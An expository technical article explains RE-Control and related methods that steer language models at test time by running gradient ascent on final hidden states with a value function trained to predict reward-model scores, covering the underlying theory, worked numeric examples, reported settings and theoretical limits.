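# Steering language models at test time with value functions trained on hidden states

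## Background: hidden states, reward models and value functions

Value-guided steering aligns a language model, here meaning that it makes the model's answers more helpful and less harmful, without changing the model itself. While the model writes an answer, a small network called the value function uses the model's internal state to predict the score that a separate quality-scoring model will give the finished answer. The method shifts the internal state in the direction that raises this prediction, and the model generates the next word from the shifted state. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach as RE-Control. Three successors, Pre-Control, BRT-Align and Pref-CTRL, followed in 2025 and 2026.

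The main alternatives to steering are fine-tuning and reranking. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and requires another training run for every new objective. Reranking leaves the weights unchanged, but it requires extra generation for every question because it samples several complete answers and keeps the best. Steering might avoid most of this extra training and generation, provided that the value function predicts well and the shifts do not damage the text.

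### How a language model generates text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The models in this literature are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how they process text. The model first turns each token into a long vector. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Part of that computation, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens; the rest uses only the vector itself. The vectors passing through the layers are called hidden states, and they carry the results of the model's processing of the text so far.

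Attention relies on stored material. For every token, each layer computes a "key" and a "value" and keeps both. When the model processes a later token, it matches that token against the stored keys to work out which earlier tokens matter, then mixes in their values accordingly. (These values have nothing to do with value functions. The clash of names is an accident.)

The last vector before the output layer is the final hidden state, o_t. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, wrote the whole loop in two lines, and Kong and colleagues use nearly the same notation:

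y_t ~ Softmax(W o_t)

h_{t+1}, o_{t+1} = f(h_t, y_t)

The output matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so multiplying it by o_t gives one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. The model samples the next token y_t from these probabilities, then processes y_t together with the stored keys and values h_t to get the next final hidden state. This repeats until the model samples a special token that ends the text. Both papers call o_t the "logit" vector, which is confusing because the scores over the vocabulary appear only after the multiplication by W.

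Editing the final hidden state changes the text by changing the probabilities of the next token. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the final hidden state is (1, 1), and the rows of W are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The logits are then 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Adding the vector (−1, 1) to the hidden state changes the logits to 0, 2 and 0 and raises the second token's probability to about 79 percent, without changing any weights. An edit to o_t affects later text only through the token the model outputs, whereas an edit to the stored keys and values directly affects the computation of later hidden states.

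### Reward models and fine-tuning

Steering needs a target, and the usual one is the output of a reward model, a network that scores a finished answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the standard recipe when they built OpenAI's InstructGPT. They showed hired labelers between four and nine answers to the same prompt, asked for a ranking, and split each ranking into pairs. For the reward model they took a language model, removed its output layer and trained it to produce a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. The loss for a pair with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l is

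−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of zero between two rewards means a labeler is equally likely to prefer either answer. With a gap of 1, the labeler has a 73 percent chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer, and with a gap of 2, an 88 percent chance. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps. An average reward of 6.2 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another average from the same reward model.

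The scores are also rough. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group with 69.6 percent accuracy. Optimizing hard for such a score can lead to reward over-optimization, where the answers get worse while the score keeps rising or otherwise stops tracking their quality.

Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model to fine-tune a language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. To limit how far the model changes, PPO stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the desired direction from its value at the start of the current round. A separate penalty reduces the reward as the model's probabilities drift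 from those of the starting model. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By Lambert's count, PPO uses four networks at once: the model in training, a frozen copy of it, the reward model and a value function.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as much easier to implement and tune, and as a standard alternative for open-weight models. However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites studies in which properly tuned PPO beat DPO. A claim that some method "beats fine-tuning" therefore depends a good deal on which kind of fine-tuning the comparison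 used and how carefully it was done.

### Best-of-N

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which requires no training of the language model. The base model generates N complete answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring answer is returned. The method is robust because it only returns text that the base model itself could have written.

The drawbacks of best-of-N sampling are the computation it requires and the delay. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, note that the user has to wait until all the candidates are complete, and that reaching a high reward may take an unreasonably large N. If good answers are rare, most of the sampling is wasted. Some of this waste could be avoided by abandoning answers that begin badly, since they usually end badly. That requires a score for unfinished text,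 which a reward model built to compare whole answers does not reliably provide.

### Value functions and the Bellman equation

Unlike a reward model, which scores a whole answer, a value function takes a partial answer and estimates the average reward that the finished answer will get if the base model completes it unaided.

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach with ammonia, and the model's answers are three tokens long. The reward comes only after the last token, and is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The base model starts with "No" 60 percent of the time and "Maybe" 40 percent of the time. We can calculate the value of each partial answer by working backwards from the last token.

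| Answer so far | What the base model does next | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No, never | ends well 90% of the time | 0.9 |
| No, but | ends well 50% of the time | 0.5 |
| Maybe not | ends well 80% of the time | 0.8 |
| Maybe outdoors | always ends badly | 0 |
| No | "never" 50%, "but" 50% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 |
| Maybe | "not" 25%, "outdoors" 75% | 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2 |
| (nothing yet) | "No" 60%, "Maybe" 40% | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 |

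Before the first token the forecast is 0.5. If the model writes "No" the forecast rises to 0.7, and if it writes "Maybe" the forecast falls to 0.2, two tokens before any reward exists. The rule behind the table is the Bellman equation. Writing s_t for the state of the text at step t:

V(s_t) = the average of V(s_{t+1}) over the base model's next tokens, while the answer is unfinished

V(s_t) = r(x, y), once the answer has ended

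Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so the whole table is too large to fill in. Researchers instead sample answers from the base model, score them, and fit a network to the results. One method uses the final reward of each full answer as the target for every partial answer within it. An answer that began with "No" and ended badly would then give a target of 0 at the token "No", and the network learns the value 0.7 only by averaging over many answers that begin with "No". The other method uses the Bellman equation, with the network's own estimate at the next step as the target. Mudgal and colleagues trained value functions both ways. They proved that the first method converges to a stationary point of the loss measured against the true value function, provided that the training answers are drawn from the base model and regularity conditions hold.

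Learned values are never exact, and the errors can build up. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) constructed a case in which the value function is off by a small fraction ε after one particular token and correct everywhere else. Choosing tokens by these values shifts the distribution of answers away from the intended one. The gap grows with ε times the square root of the answer's length, until the two distributions barely overlap.

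PPO also uses a value function, but during training, as a baseline for measuring whether a token turned out better or worse than expected, as Lambert explains. Controlled decoding uses the value function during generation. For each candidate next token z, Mudgal and colleagues multiply the base model's probability by exp(λ V), where V is the value of the text with z added and λ sets the strength, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. In the bleach example, setting λ = 2 raises the chance of opening with "No" from 60 to 80 percent. Setting λ = 0 leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. They proved that this reweighting gives the best possible tradeoff, at each token, between expected reward and drift from the base model.

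A coarser version of the method samples several short blocks of text, keeps the block with the highest value and continues from there. It reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples, so a usable forecast of the reward can avoid much of the sampling that reranking wastes.

### Earlier attempts at steering

Researchers steered language models by changing their internal states before RE-Control. In Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), Dathathri and colleagues attached a small classifier to the 345-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. One classifier, trained on labelled movie reviews, distinguished positive from negative sentiment. At each token, they computed the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the stored keys and values, which is the direction of change that raises the output fastest. They took three to ten steps in that direction and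 ran the model again on the altered state. They also kept the result close to the unmodified model's probabilities, because they had found that unchecked gradient steps soon produced unrealistic text that the classifier still scored highly.

Dathathri and colleagues had already compared steering with reranking, with mixed results. When the goal was a topic such as science or politics, human annotators judged 11 percent of ordinary samples to be on topic, 16 percent after reranking and 47 percent after steering. For sentiment, reranking alone reached 41.5 percent accuracy and steering alone 39.6 percent, and the steered text was less fluent, at 2.79 against 3.65 on a five-point scale. Using both reached 73.7 percent. Dathathri and colleagues say reranking did well on sentiment because GPT-2 often writes negative sentences unprompted, so a few samples usually contain one. Helpfulness is presumably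 more like sentiment, since a competent chat model often writes helpful answers without steering. That would make reranking a strong competitor to RE-Control and its successors.

PPLM's sentiment classifier was trained on labelled sentences rather than on the rewards of finished answers, and the method optimized only for the next token. It also required backpropagation through the language model at every step.

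Static steering takes less compute. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on controlling models through their internal states, and uses honesty to illustrate the early method. Researchers run the model on instructions to be honest and on instructions to lie, subtract one set of hidden states from the other, and use the difference as a steering direction. Inference-time intervention, a similar method from Li and colleagues, adds a fixed vector at every token inside selected parts of the attention layers. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, it raised the truthfulness of the Alpaca model from 32.5 to 65.1 percent, but stronger steering made the model less helpful.

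A fixed vector is limited because it pushes the hidden state in the same direction at every token, however well the answer is going. Li and colleagues observe that adding a linear classifier's weights to the hidden state amounts to one gradient step on the classifier's output, and that gradient has the same direction everywhere. The gradient of a network with a nonlinear layer depends on the current hidden state, so the push can change as the answer develops.

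Prefix scorers, the networks behind controlled decoding, use unfinished text to predict properties of the finished text. Yang and Klein (2021) trained such predictors in *FUDGE* and used them to reweight the 200 most likely next tokens. When completing couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, FUDGE got the metre, rhyme and sentence ending all correct 44 percent of the time, and PPLM never did. Yang and Klein found that PPLM's predictors of metre and rhyme were very poor, and suspected that this information is hard to extract from the last hidden layer. FUDGE's predictors read the raw text instead. Rhyme is very different from helpfulness and GPT-2 is a small model, but a value function on hidden states is also limited to the information it can extract from them.

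Prefix scorers require a lot of computation. The scorer of Mudgal and colleagues was a fine-tuned language model of the same size as the base model it guided, and it had to run alongside at every token. RE-Control instead applies a value function of only two or three layers to a hidden state that the base model has already computed. Kong and colleagues also argue that editing hidden states is more flexible than reweighting tokens. For the final hidden state, the difference is smaller than this suggests, because adding a control signal u_t there adds W u_t to the logits. The clearer advantage is that, at each token, the same small network predicts the reward from the hidden state and gives the direction in which to move that state to raise the prediction.

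## How RE-Control trains and applies its controller

Kong and colleagues built RE-Control on optimal control theory, which engineers use to steer robots and vehicles. A control problem involves a system whose state changes over time, partly at random, and a controller that can apply a signal at each step. The goal is to choose signals that maximize the total reward over a run. In RE-Control, the system is the base model, a run is one answer, and the reward is the score of the finished answer.

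### The language model as a controlled system

Control theorists write the next state as a function of the current state, the control signal and a random disturbance:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t, ω_t)

For a language model, the state s_t consists of the stored keys and values h_t and the final hidden state o_t. The only randomness comes from sampling the token y_t, so the same state and token always lead to the same next state. The prompt determines the starting state, and generation ends when the model samples the end-of-text token.

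An ordinary language model has no input for a control signal. Kong and colleagues add one to each part of the state:

y_t ~ Softmax(W(o_t + u_t^o))

h_{t+1}, o_{t+1} = f(h_t + u_t^h, y_t)

When both signals are zero, this is the usual generation loop. A controller can also edit only part of the state, and Kong and colleagues edited only the final hidden state in all their experiments. In that case u_t^h is zero, and the control signal u_t is the vector added to o_t. They expect that editing the keys and values as well would improve the results, but they left this for future work.

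The reward is zero at every token until the answer ends, and then equals r(x, y). A reward model usually provides this score, but a simple rule would also work, such as 1 for a summary of fewer than ten words and 0 for a longer one. The controller should maximize

E[R] − λ Σ_t ‖u_t‖²

where E[R] is the expected reward, ‖u_t‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the control signal, and λ sets the price of intervening. If λ is 0.1, adding the vector (−1, 1) costs 0.2 at each token. Doubling the vector quadruples the cost, so several small edits are cheaper than one large edit of the same total length. Kong and colleagues include the penalty to prevent reward over-optimization and to keep the text fluent.

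The penalty measures distance in the space of hidden states, which only roughly reflects how much the text changes. In the three-token example from the background section, the rows of W were (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises one logit by 2, and adding (0, 1) raises another by 1, but the penalty is the same for both. Dathathri and colleagues kept PPLM's next-token probabilities close to the original ones, partly by blending the two sets before sampling. RE-Control doesn't do this, so it depends more on keeping the control signal small.

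### One round of policy iteration

Policy iteration is a standard way to solve control problems. A policy is a rule that assigns a control signal to every state. Each round has two steps. The evaluation step computes the value function of the current policy, and the improvement step creates a new policy that chooses the signal leading to the highest value in each state. The new policy has its own value function, so the two steps repeat until the policy stops changing.

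Kong and colleagues run only one round of policy iteration. Their starting policy is never to intervene, so the evaluation step estimates the value function of the unaided base model. The improvement step is the steering itself. They stop after one round to avoid moving far from the base model's original states.

After one round of training, the controller relies on value estimates that don't account for its own later edits. In the bleach example, an answer beginning with "No" has a value of 0.7 and one beginning with "Maybe" has a value of 0.2, mainly because the base model so often continues "Maybe" with "outdoors". Suppose an ideal controller could always secure the better second token. The true values would then be 0.9 after "No" and 0.8 after "Maybe", so the first token would hardly matter. A controller trained for one round would still use 0.7 and 0.2 and steer strongly towards "No".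 After a second round, it would use the new values and steer less, so extra rounds do not always lead to larger edits.

Research on offline reinforcement learning, which trains a controller on recorded data without letting it act, gives a practical reason to stop after one round. Later rounds require estimating the value of a policy that did not produce the data. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) found that a single round often did better than repeated rounds on a broad set of problems, and that when repeated rounds struggled, the cause was often inaccurate value estimates. Repeated rounds could do better when the dataset was large and the recorded actions covered the possibilities well. RE-Control's training data lack this coverage because every control signal in them is zero. A proper second round would need new answers, generated with steering switched on and scored again.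 Kong and colleagues list further rounds as future work.

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that one-round methods avoid evaluating a policy on actions outside the data. RE-Control has this advantage when it trains the value function but not when it steers, because it then applies the value function to shifted hidden states that the base model did not produce during data collection.

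### Training the value function

The base model first writes one answer to each training prompt, without steering, and the reward model scores it. Kong and colleagues save each answer's score and its final hidden state at every token. The rest of training needs neither the base model nor the reward model.

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, has 161,000 training examples. One 128-token answer per prompt would give about 20 million hidden states to train on. The dataset also records which of two answers a person preferred, but these preferences affect the value function only through the reward model.

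The network then learns by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and a target v_t, summed over all tokens of all answers:

L = Σ (V(s_t) − v_t)²

v_t = V(s_{t+1}), if y_t is not the end-of-text token

v_t = r(x, y), if y_t is the end-of-text token

Suppose an answer has a reward of 1 and three saved states, the last of which produced the end-of-text token. The network predicts 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, so the targets are 0.6, 0.5 and 1, and the loss is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.30. Training moves the first prediction up, the second down and the third up. On the next pass, the second state has a better target because the third prediction has moved closer to the reward.

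Training treats the targets as fixed numbers, even though the network produced most of them. Researchers call this stopping the gradient. Without it, training could also reduce the first error by lowering the second prediction from 0.6 towards 0.4, which would pull a forecast based on more text towards one based on less.

Mudgal and colleagues used nearly the same loss for one version of controlled decoding. Their target averages the value over every possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities, so the base model has to be available throughout training. RE-Control uses only the token that the base model actually sampled, which takes less computation but makes the targets noisier. The noise should average out, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of the targets. But with one answer per prompt, the training data rarely contain two continuations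 of the same partial answer. The network can therefore average only across different prompts, which works if similar hidden states have similar expected rewards.

Another weakness is that the reward enters the training targets only at the last token. In a lookup table updated one pass at a time, information about the reward would move back one token per pass. A neural network spreads this information faster because changing its weights affects many predictions at once, but the target for an early token is still an estimate built on a long chain of other estimates. Pre-Control, the method in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), shortens this chain by using targets that blend the predictions at many later tokens with the final reward.

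Kong and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, and several of the samples they print stop mid-sentence. An answer cut off at the limit has no end-of-text token, and the published loss does not define a target for its last state.

### What the value function takes as input

Strictly, policy iteration requires a value function of the full state, including the stored keys and values, because the final hidden state o_t alone does not determine how the text will continue. Two partial answers could have the same o_t, and so the same next-token probabilities, but different stored keys and values, which could make their later tokens differ.

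Kong and colleagues acknowledge this requirement in the published paper, though they did not mention it in their June 2024 preprint. They also point out that the controller can take the full state as input and still edit only part of it. However, the store of keys and values grows with every token, while a simple network needs an input of fixed size. To solve this, they suggest a form of attention that would compare a learned vector with all the keys and use the resulting weights to combine the stored values into a single vector. The network would receive that vector alongside o_t.

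Their experiments use the simpler design, in which the value function takes only o_t. They report that this was enough for good results.

### Steering one token

At each token, the controller starts with a control signal of zero and improves it by gradient ascent:

u_t ← u_t + α ∇V(o_t + u_t)

Here ∇V is the gradient of the predicted reward and α is the step size. After n updates, the base model samples the next token from the shifted state. In pseudocode, one token looks like this:

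```
inputs: stored keys and values h, final hidden state o,
        value function V, output matrix W,
        step size alpha, number of updates n

u = 0
repeat n times:
    g = gradient of V at (o + u)
    u = u + alpha * g

p = softmax(W (o + u))
y = sample a token from p

if y is the end-of-text token:
    stop
else:
    h, o = base_model(h, y)
```

The control signal starts again from zero at the next token.

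A small case shows what the updates do. Take the hidden state (1, 1) and the three-token vocabulary from before, and suppose that the value function is

V(o) = 0.5 max(o_2, 0) − 0.5 max(o_1, 0)

where o_1 and o_2 are the two entries of the hidden state. At (1, 1) the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). With a step size of 0.5, each of the first four updates therefore adds (−0.25, 0.25).

| Number of updates | Shifted hidden state | Predicted reward | Token probabilities (%) |
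|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 67, 24, 9 |
| 1 | (0.75, 1.25) | 0.25 | 50, 39, 11 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 33, 55, 12 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | 1 | 11, 79, 11 |
| 20 | (0, 6) | 3 | 0.2, 99.5, 0.2 |

After four updates, the first entry reaches zero and its term in V becomes flat. Later updates raise only the second entry. Static steering could not change direction in this way.

The last row shows how the method can go wrong. If the reward model never gives a score above 1, a reward of 3 is impossible. The value function can still predict it, and further updates would raise the prediction without limit. Because gradient ascent is designed to raise V, a rise in V during steering is not evidence that the answer has improved.

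The update also differs slightly from the improvement step in textbook policy iteration. The textbook step chooses the control signal that gives the highest average value of the next state. RE-Control instead raises the value of the current, shifted state, which avoids trying out possible next tokens. By the Bellman equation, the two agree if V is exact at the shifted state. But the value network learned only from unshifted states, so the approximation is likely to get worse as the shift grows.

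### How small steps replace the penalty

Kong and colleagues omit the explicit penalty weighted by λ from the update rule. Instead, they limit the control signal by using a small step size and few updates, which they call implicit regularization.

The connection is easiest to see where the gradient is constant. Call it g. After n updates the control signal is u = αn g. With the explicit penalty, the controller would choose u at each token to maximize

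g · u − λ‖u‖²

The maximum is where the derivative g − 2λu equals zero, so u = g/(2λ). The two control signals are identical when

λ = 1/(2αn)

Halving either the step size or the number of updates is then the same as doubling the penalty. In the worked example, four updates with a step size of 0.5 correspond to λ = 0.25.

In practice, the match is only approximate. The networks in RE-Control are piecewise linear, so their gradient is constant within a region of hidden states and changes abruptly at the boundary. The controller takes longer steps in steeper regions, and the only limit on the total distance is αn times the largest gradient norm along the way. An explicit penalty would penalize each further step more than the last, however steep the region.

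The scale of the rewards also affects how far the hidden state moves. If all of a reward model's scores doubled, the gradients of an accurate value function would double too, and the same α and n would move the hidden state about twice as far. Dathathri and colleagues reduced this problem in PPLM by dividing each gradient by a power of its length. RE-Control uses the raw gradient, so a step size that works for one value function may be far too large or too small for another.

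### Reported settings

Kong and colleagues tested RE-Control only on HH-RLHF in the preprint and added SHP in the published version. SHP is a Stanford dataset of Reddit questions with pairs of comments, where users rated one comment in each pair as more helpful. The base models were Vicuna-7B, Falcon-7B and Llama3-8B, all open-weight chat models.

| Dataset | Base model | Layers in value function | Step size α | Number of updates n | α × n |
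|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B | 3 | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| HH-RLHF | Falcon-7B | 2 | 0.2 | 200 | 40 |
| SHP | Vicuna-7B | 2 | 1.0 | 50 | 50 |
| SHP | Llama3-8B | 2 | 1.0 | 30 | 30 |

By the formula above, these settings correspond to λ values between 0.01 and about 0.03. Each gradient update is a small calculation, but a 128-token answer takes 3,840 of them with the first setting and 25,600 with the second.

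Every value function had a hidden width of 4,096. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) describes a three-layer version in which the first two layers each turn 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 and set negative results to zero, and the third produces the prediction. It has about 34 million weights, or half a percent of the size of a seven-billion-parameter base model. Kong and colleagues trained each network for 100 passes through the data with the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 512.

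Kong and colleagues used a reward model based on LLaMA-7B for HH-RLHF and the larger UltraRM-13B for SHP. They had used a different reward model for SHP while the paper was under review, but replaced it after finding it unreliable. Changing the reward model requires rescoring the saved answers and training a new value function, but the answers and their hidden states can be reused.

They chose α and n on 1,000 examples held out from the training data, by maximizing the sum of the average reward, a diversity score that falls when the text repeats itself, and a coherence score for how closely the answer relates to the prompt. This selection takes the place of setting λ, so its weaknesses matter. Diversity and coherence cannot exceed 1, but the reward has no upper limit. A setting that raised the average reward by 0.5 would score higher even if diversity fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and coherence stayed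 the same. The reward also comes from the model that supplied the training targets, so the selection cannot detect answers that this model overrates.

Ashrafi and colleagues used different settings when they reran RE-Control with its official code. They made 100 updates per token, with a step size of 0.5 on HH-RLHF and 1.0 on SHP, and allowed answers of up to 256 tokens. For Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, α × n was therefore 50, more than three times the published figure. The edits were not necessarily three times as large, because they also used UltraRM for both datasets and trained new value functions.

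## What the theory guarantees and where it stops

Because RE-Control edits only the final hidden state, its effect on the text is simple enough to calculate exactly. The calculation shows which edits the controller would make with a perfect value function, and why it may make different ones with a network trained on RE-Control's data.

### Editing the final hidden state shifts the logits

The output layer multiplies the final hidden state by W, so with a control signal u_t the logits become

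W(o_t + u_t) = W o_t + W u_t

The edit adds w_y · u_t to the logit of each token y, where w_y is that token's row of W. The model has already stored the keys and values for the current position when the edit is applied, so the next state f(h_t, y_t) depends on the edit only through the sampled token y_t. If the steered and unsteered models sample the same token, they continue from identical states.

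This holds as long as nothing nonlinear comes between the edit and W. Many transformers rescale the last vector before the output layer, so the edit has to come after that step, as it does in Kong and colleagues' equations. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that edits at earlier layers add a second term to the last vector, which contains all the changes they cause in the later layers' computations.

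The hidden-state edits tested in RE-Control are less flexible than controlled decoding because they cannot produce every possible change in the token probabilities. Vicuna-7B has 32,000 tokens but hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the possible shifts W u_t cover a small part of the space of logits. Controlled decoding can raise or lower each candidate token separately. This contradicts the reason Kong and colleagues give for suggesting that RE-Control may combine better with prompting than controlled decoding does, which is that editing hidden states is "more flexible than merely changing the final token probability".

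A method that only influences the choice of token can still have a large effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train one fixed vector, which they added at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and a fully trained one. The vector acted mostly on the first token of the answer, making "To" more likely. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The effect was weaker in Llama3.1-8B. A controller could therefore achieve a lot by changing a few tokens, provided that its value function can identify the right ones.

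### The gradient of a perfect value function

Let Q(h, y) be the expected reward if the next token is y and the base model then finishes the answer unaided. The value of the current state is the average of Q over the possible next tokens:

V(h, o) = Σ_y p(y|o) Q(h, y), where p = softmax(W o)

Editing o leaves h unchanged, so it changes the probabilities but not the Q values. The gradient of each probability is

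∇p(y|o) = p(y|o) (w_y − w̄), where w̄ = Σ_z p(z|o) w_z

Multiplying by Q(h, y) and summing over the tokens gives Σ p(y|o) Q(h, y) w_y − V w̄. Since w̄ is itself an average of the rows, this simplifies to

∇V = Σ_y p(y|o) (Q(h, y) − V) w_y

Each token shifts the hidden state along its own row of W, in the row's direction if the token is better than average and in the opposite direction if it is worse. The size of the shift is proportional to the token's current probability, so an excellent token that the base model almost never chooses has little influence.

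Take a hidden state o = (1, 0) and three tokens:

| Token | Row of W | Q | Probability | Q − V | Contribution to gradient | Probability after a step of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.665 | −0.174 | (−0.116, 0) | 0.553 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.245 | 0.426 | (0, 0.104) | 0.323 |
| C | (−1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.126 | (−0.011, 0) | 0.124 |

The expected reward V is 0.374 and its gradient is about (−0.127, 0.104). A gradient step of size 2 moves the hidden state to (0.746, 0.209) and raises V to about 0.431. Further steps could raise V more, but never above 0.8, because V is an average of the three Q values. An exact value function therefore can't predict more reward than the best next token would give, although the trained network in RE-Control can.

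### What the trained network learns instead

RE-Control's value function sees only o, and it trains only on unedited states. In those states, o also summarizes the context, so a hidden state typical of good answers usually comes with a good answer so far. The best possible prediction from o alone averages over all the contexts that produce it. If Q̄(o, y) is the average of Q(h, y) over those contexts, then

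V̄(o) = Σ_y p(y|o) Q̄(o, y)

Both factors now depend on o, so the gradient has two terms:

∇V̄ = Σ_y p(y|o) (Q̄(o, y) − V̄) w_y + Σ_y p(y|o) ∇Q̄(o, y)

The first term favours tokens that lead to good answers. The second term points from hidden states typical of answers that are going badly towards those typical of successful ones, which amounts to favouring better contexts. Steering can't deliver this second improvement because it doesn't change the text so far.

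For example, a reward model might give higher scores to answers about cooking than about hacking a bank account. Suppose hidden states in cooking conversations have a larger first entry, which makes the second term in the worked example (0.35, 0). The full gradient is then (0.223, 0.104). A step of size 2 raises the predicted reward by about 0.12. But it raises the probability of token A, the worst of the three, from 67 to 74 percent, and the true expected reward falls from 0.374 to 0.342.

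Controlled decoding is less exposed to this problem. It compares different continuations of the same text, so anything that depends only on the text so far multiplies every candidate's weight by the same factor and cancels out. But a value function that mostly tracks the context does little to distinguish the candidates. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, trained value models to predict the final reward from every partial answer. The predictions became nearly uniform within an answer, especially after the first few tokens, and distinguished poorly between good and bad tokens.

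Also giving the network the stored keys and values, as Kong and colleagues suggest, might not separate the two terms. Steering changes o while the context stays the same, and the training data contain no such cases because the context determines o in unedited text.

This argument follows from the definitions, but it doesn't establish how large the second term is in a real model. The closest experiments use probes, small predictors trained on hidden states. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) searched three models for the directions that best detect truthfulness and sentiment and the directions that best steer them. They compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally. The best detecting direction and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

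Their explanation involves noise. Suppose the average hidden states of true and false statements differ by (1, 1), but among statements of the same kind, the two entries vary independently and the second has nine times the variance of the first. The best linear detector then weights the entries in the ratio 1 to 1/9, because the second is less reliable. But moving the average hidden state of false statements to that of true ones requires changing both entries equally. Steering worked best in directions closer to this difference between the averages. Training a value function to minimize squared error similarly favors giving noisy entries less weight, so its gradient could be a poor steering direction even without the context problem.

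*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) adds that trained probes pick up directions that have little effect on the model's later computation. Restricting the probes to directions with large effects substantially improved steering and largely preserved detection. In reinforcement learning outside language models, *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) similarly found that representations trained to predict value were not the best for choosing actions, even when the value estimates were reliable.

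Predicting whether an answer will succeed is closer to RE-Control's task. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a 2.6-billion-parameter model's reasoning about logic problems. The probe ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 76 percent of the time. Steering along directions from earlier probes of the same model did not improve its answers, but Kirin limits this finding to the methods, strengths and sample sizes tried. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), steering along a probe's exact gradient changed none of 400 answers. This test was meant to confirm that the steering worked at all, so the paper draws no conclusion from it either way.

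None of these experiments used a value function trained on reward-model scores. They mean we cannot assume that a value function that predicts well will also steer well, but they do not show that RE-Control's gradients are useless.

### The exact optimum under a KL penalty

Theoretical work on alignment usually measures drift from the base model by KL divergence. This is the average, over text from the steered model, of the logarithm of the steered probability divided by the base probability. It is zero when the two models are identical, and its unit is the nat. If β is the price of one nat of drift, the goal is to maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The exact solution multiplies the base model's probability of each complete answer by an exponential in its reward:

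π*(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it directly would require the reward of every possible answer. The token-level form avoids this:

π*(next token) ∝ p(next token) × E[exp(r/β)]

The expectation is over the base model's completions of the answer after that token. An exact value function for E[exp(r/β)] would therefore allow exact sampling, one token at a time.

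RE-Control learns the plain expected reward E[r] instead. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this leads to the wrong choice. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1. In the other, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, so its expected reward is 0.05. As guidance by expected reward gets stronger, it ends up always choosing the first branch. But a controller that can also steer the later choice in the second branch could get a reward of 1 there.

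The exact solution accounts for this by scoring each branch with β log E[exp(r/β)]. The first branch scores 0.1 for every β. The second scores about 0.08 when β is 1, because the penalty for steering the later choice is too large, and 0.70 when β is 0.1.

This does not contradict the optimality proof of Mudgal and colleagues, because their objective assumes that the base model finishes the answer without steering. RE-Control makes the same assumption, even though it keeps steering at every later token.

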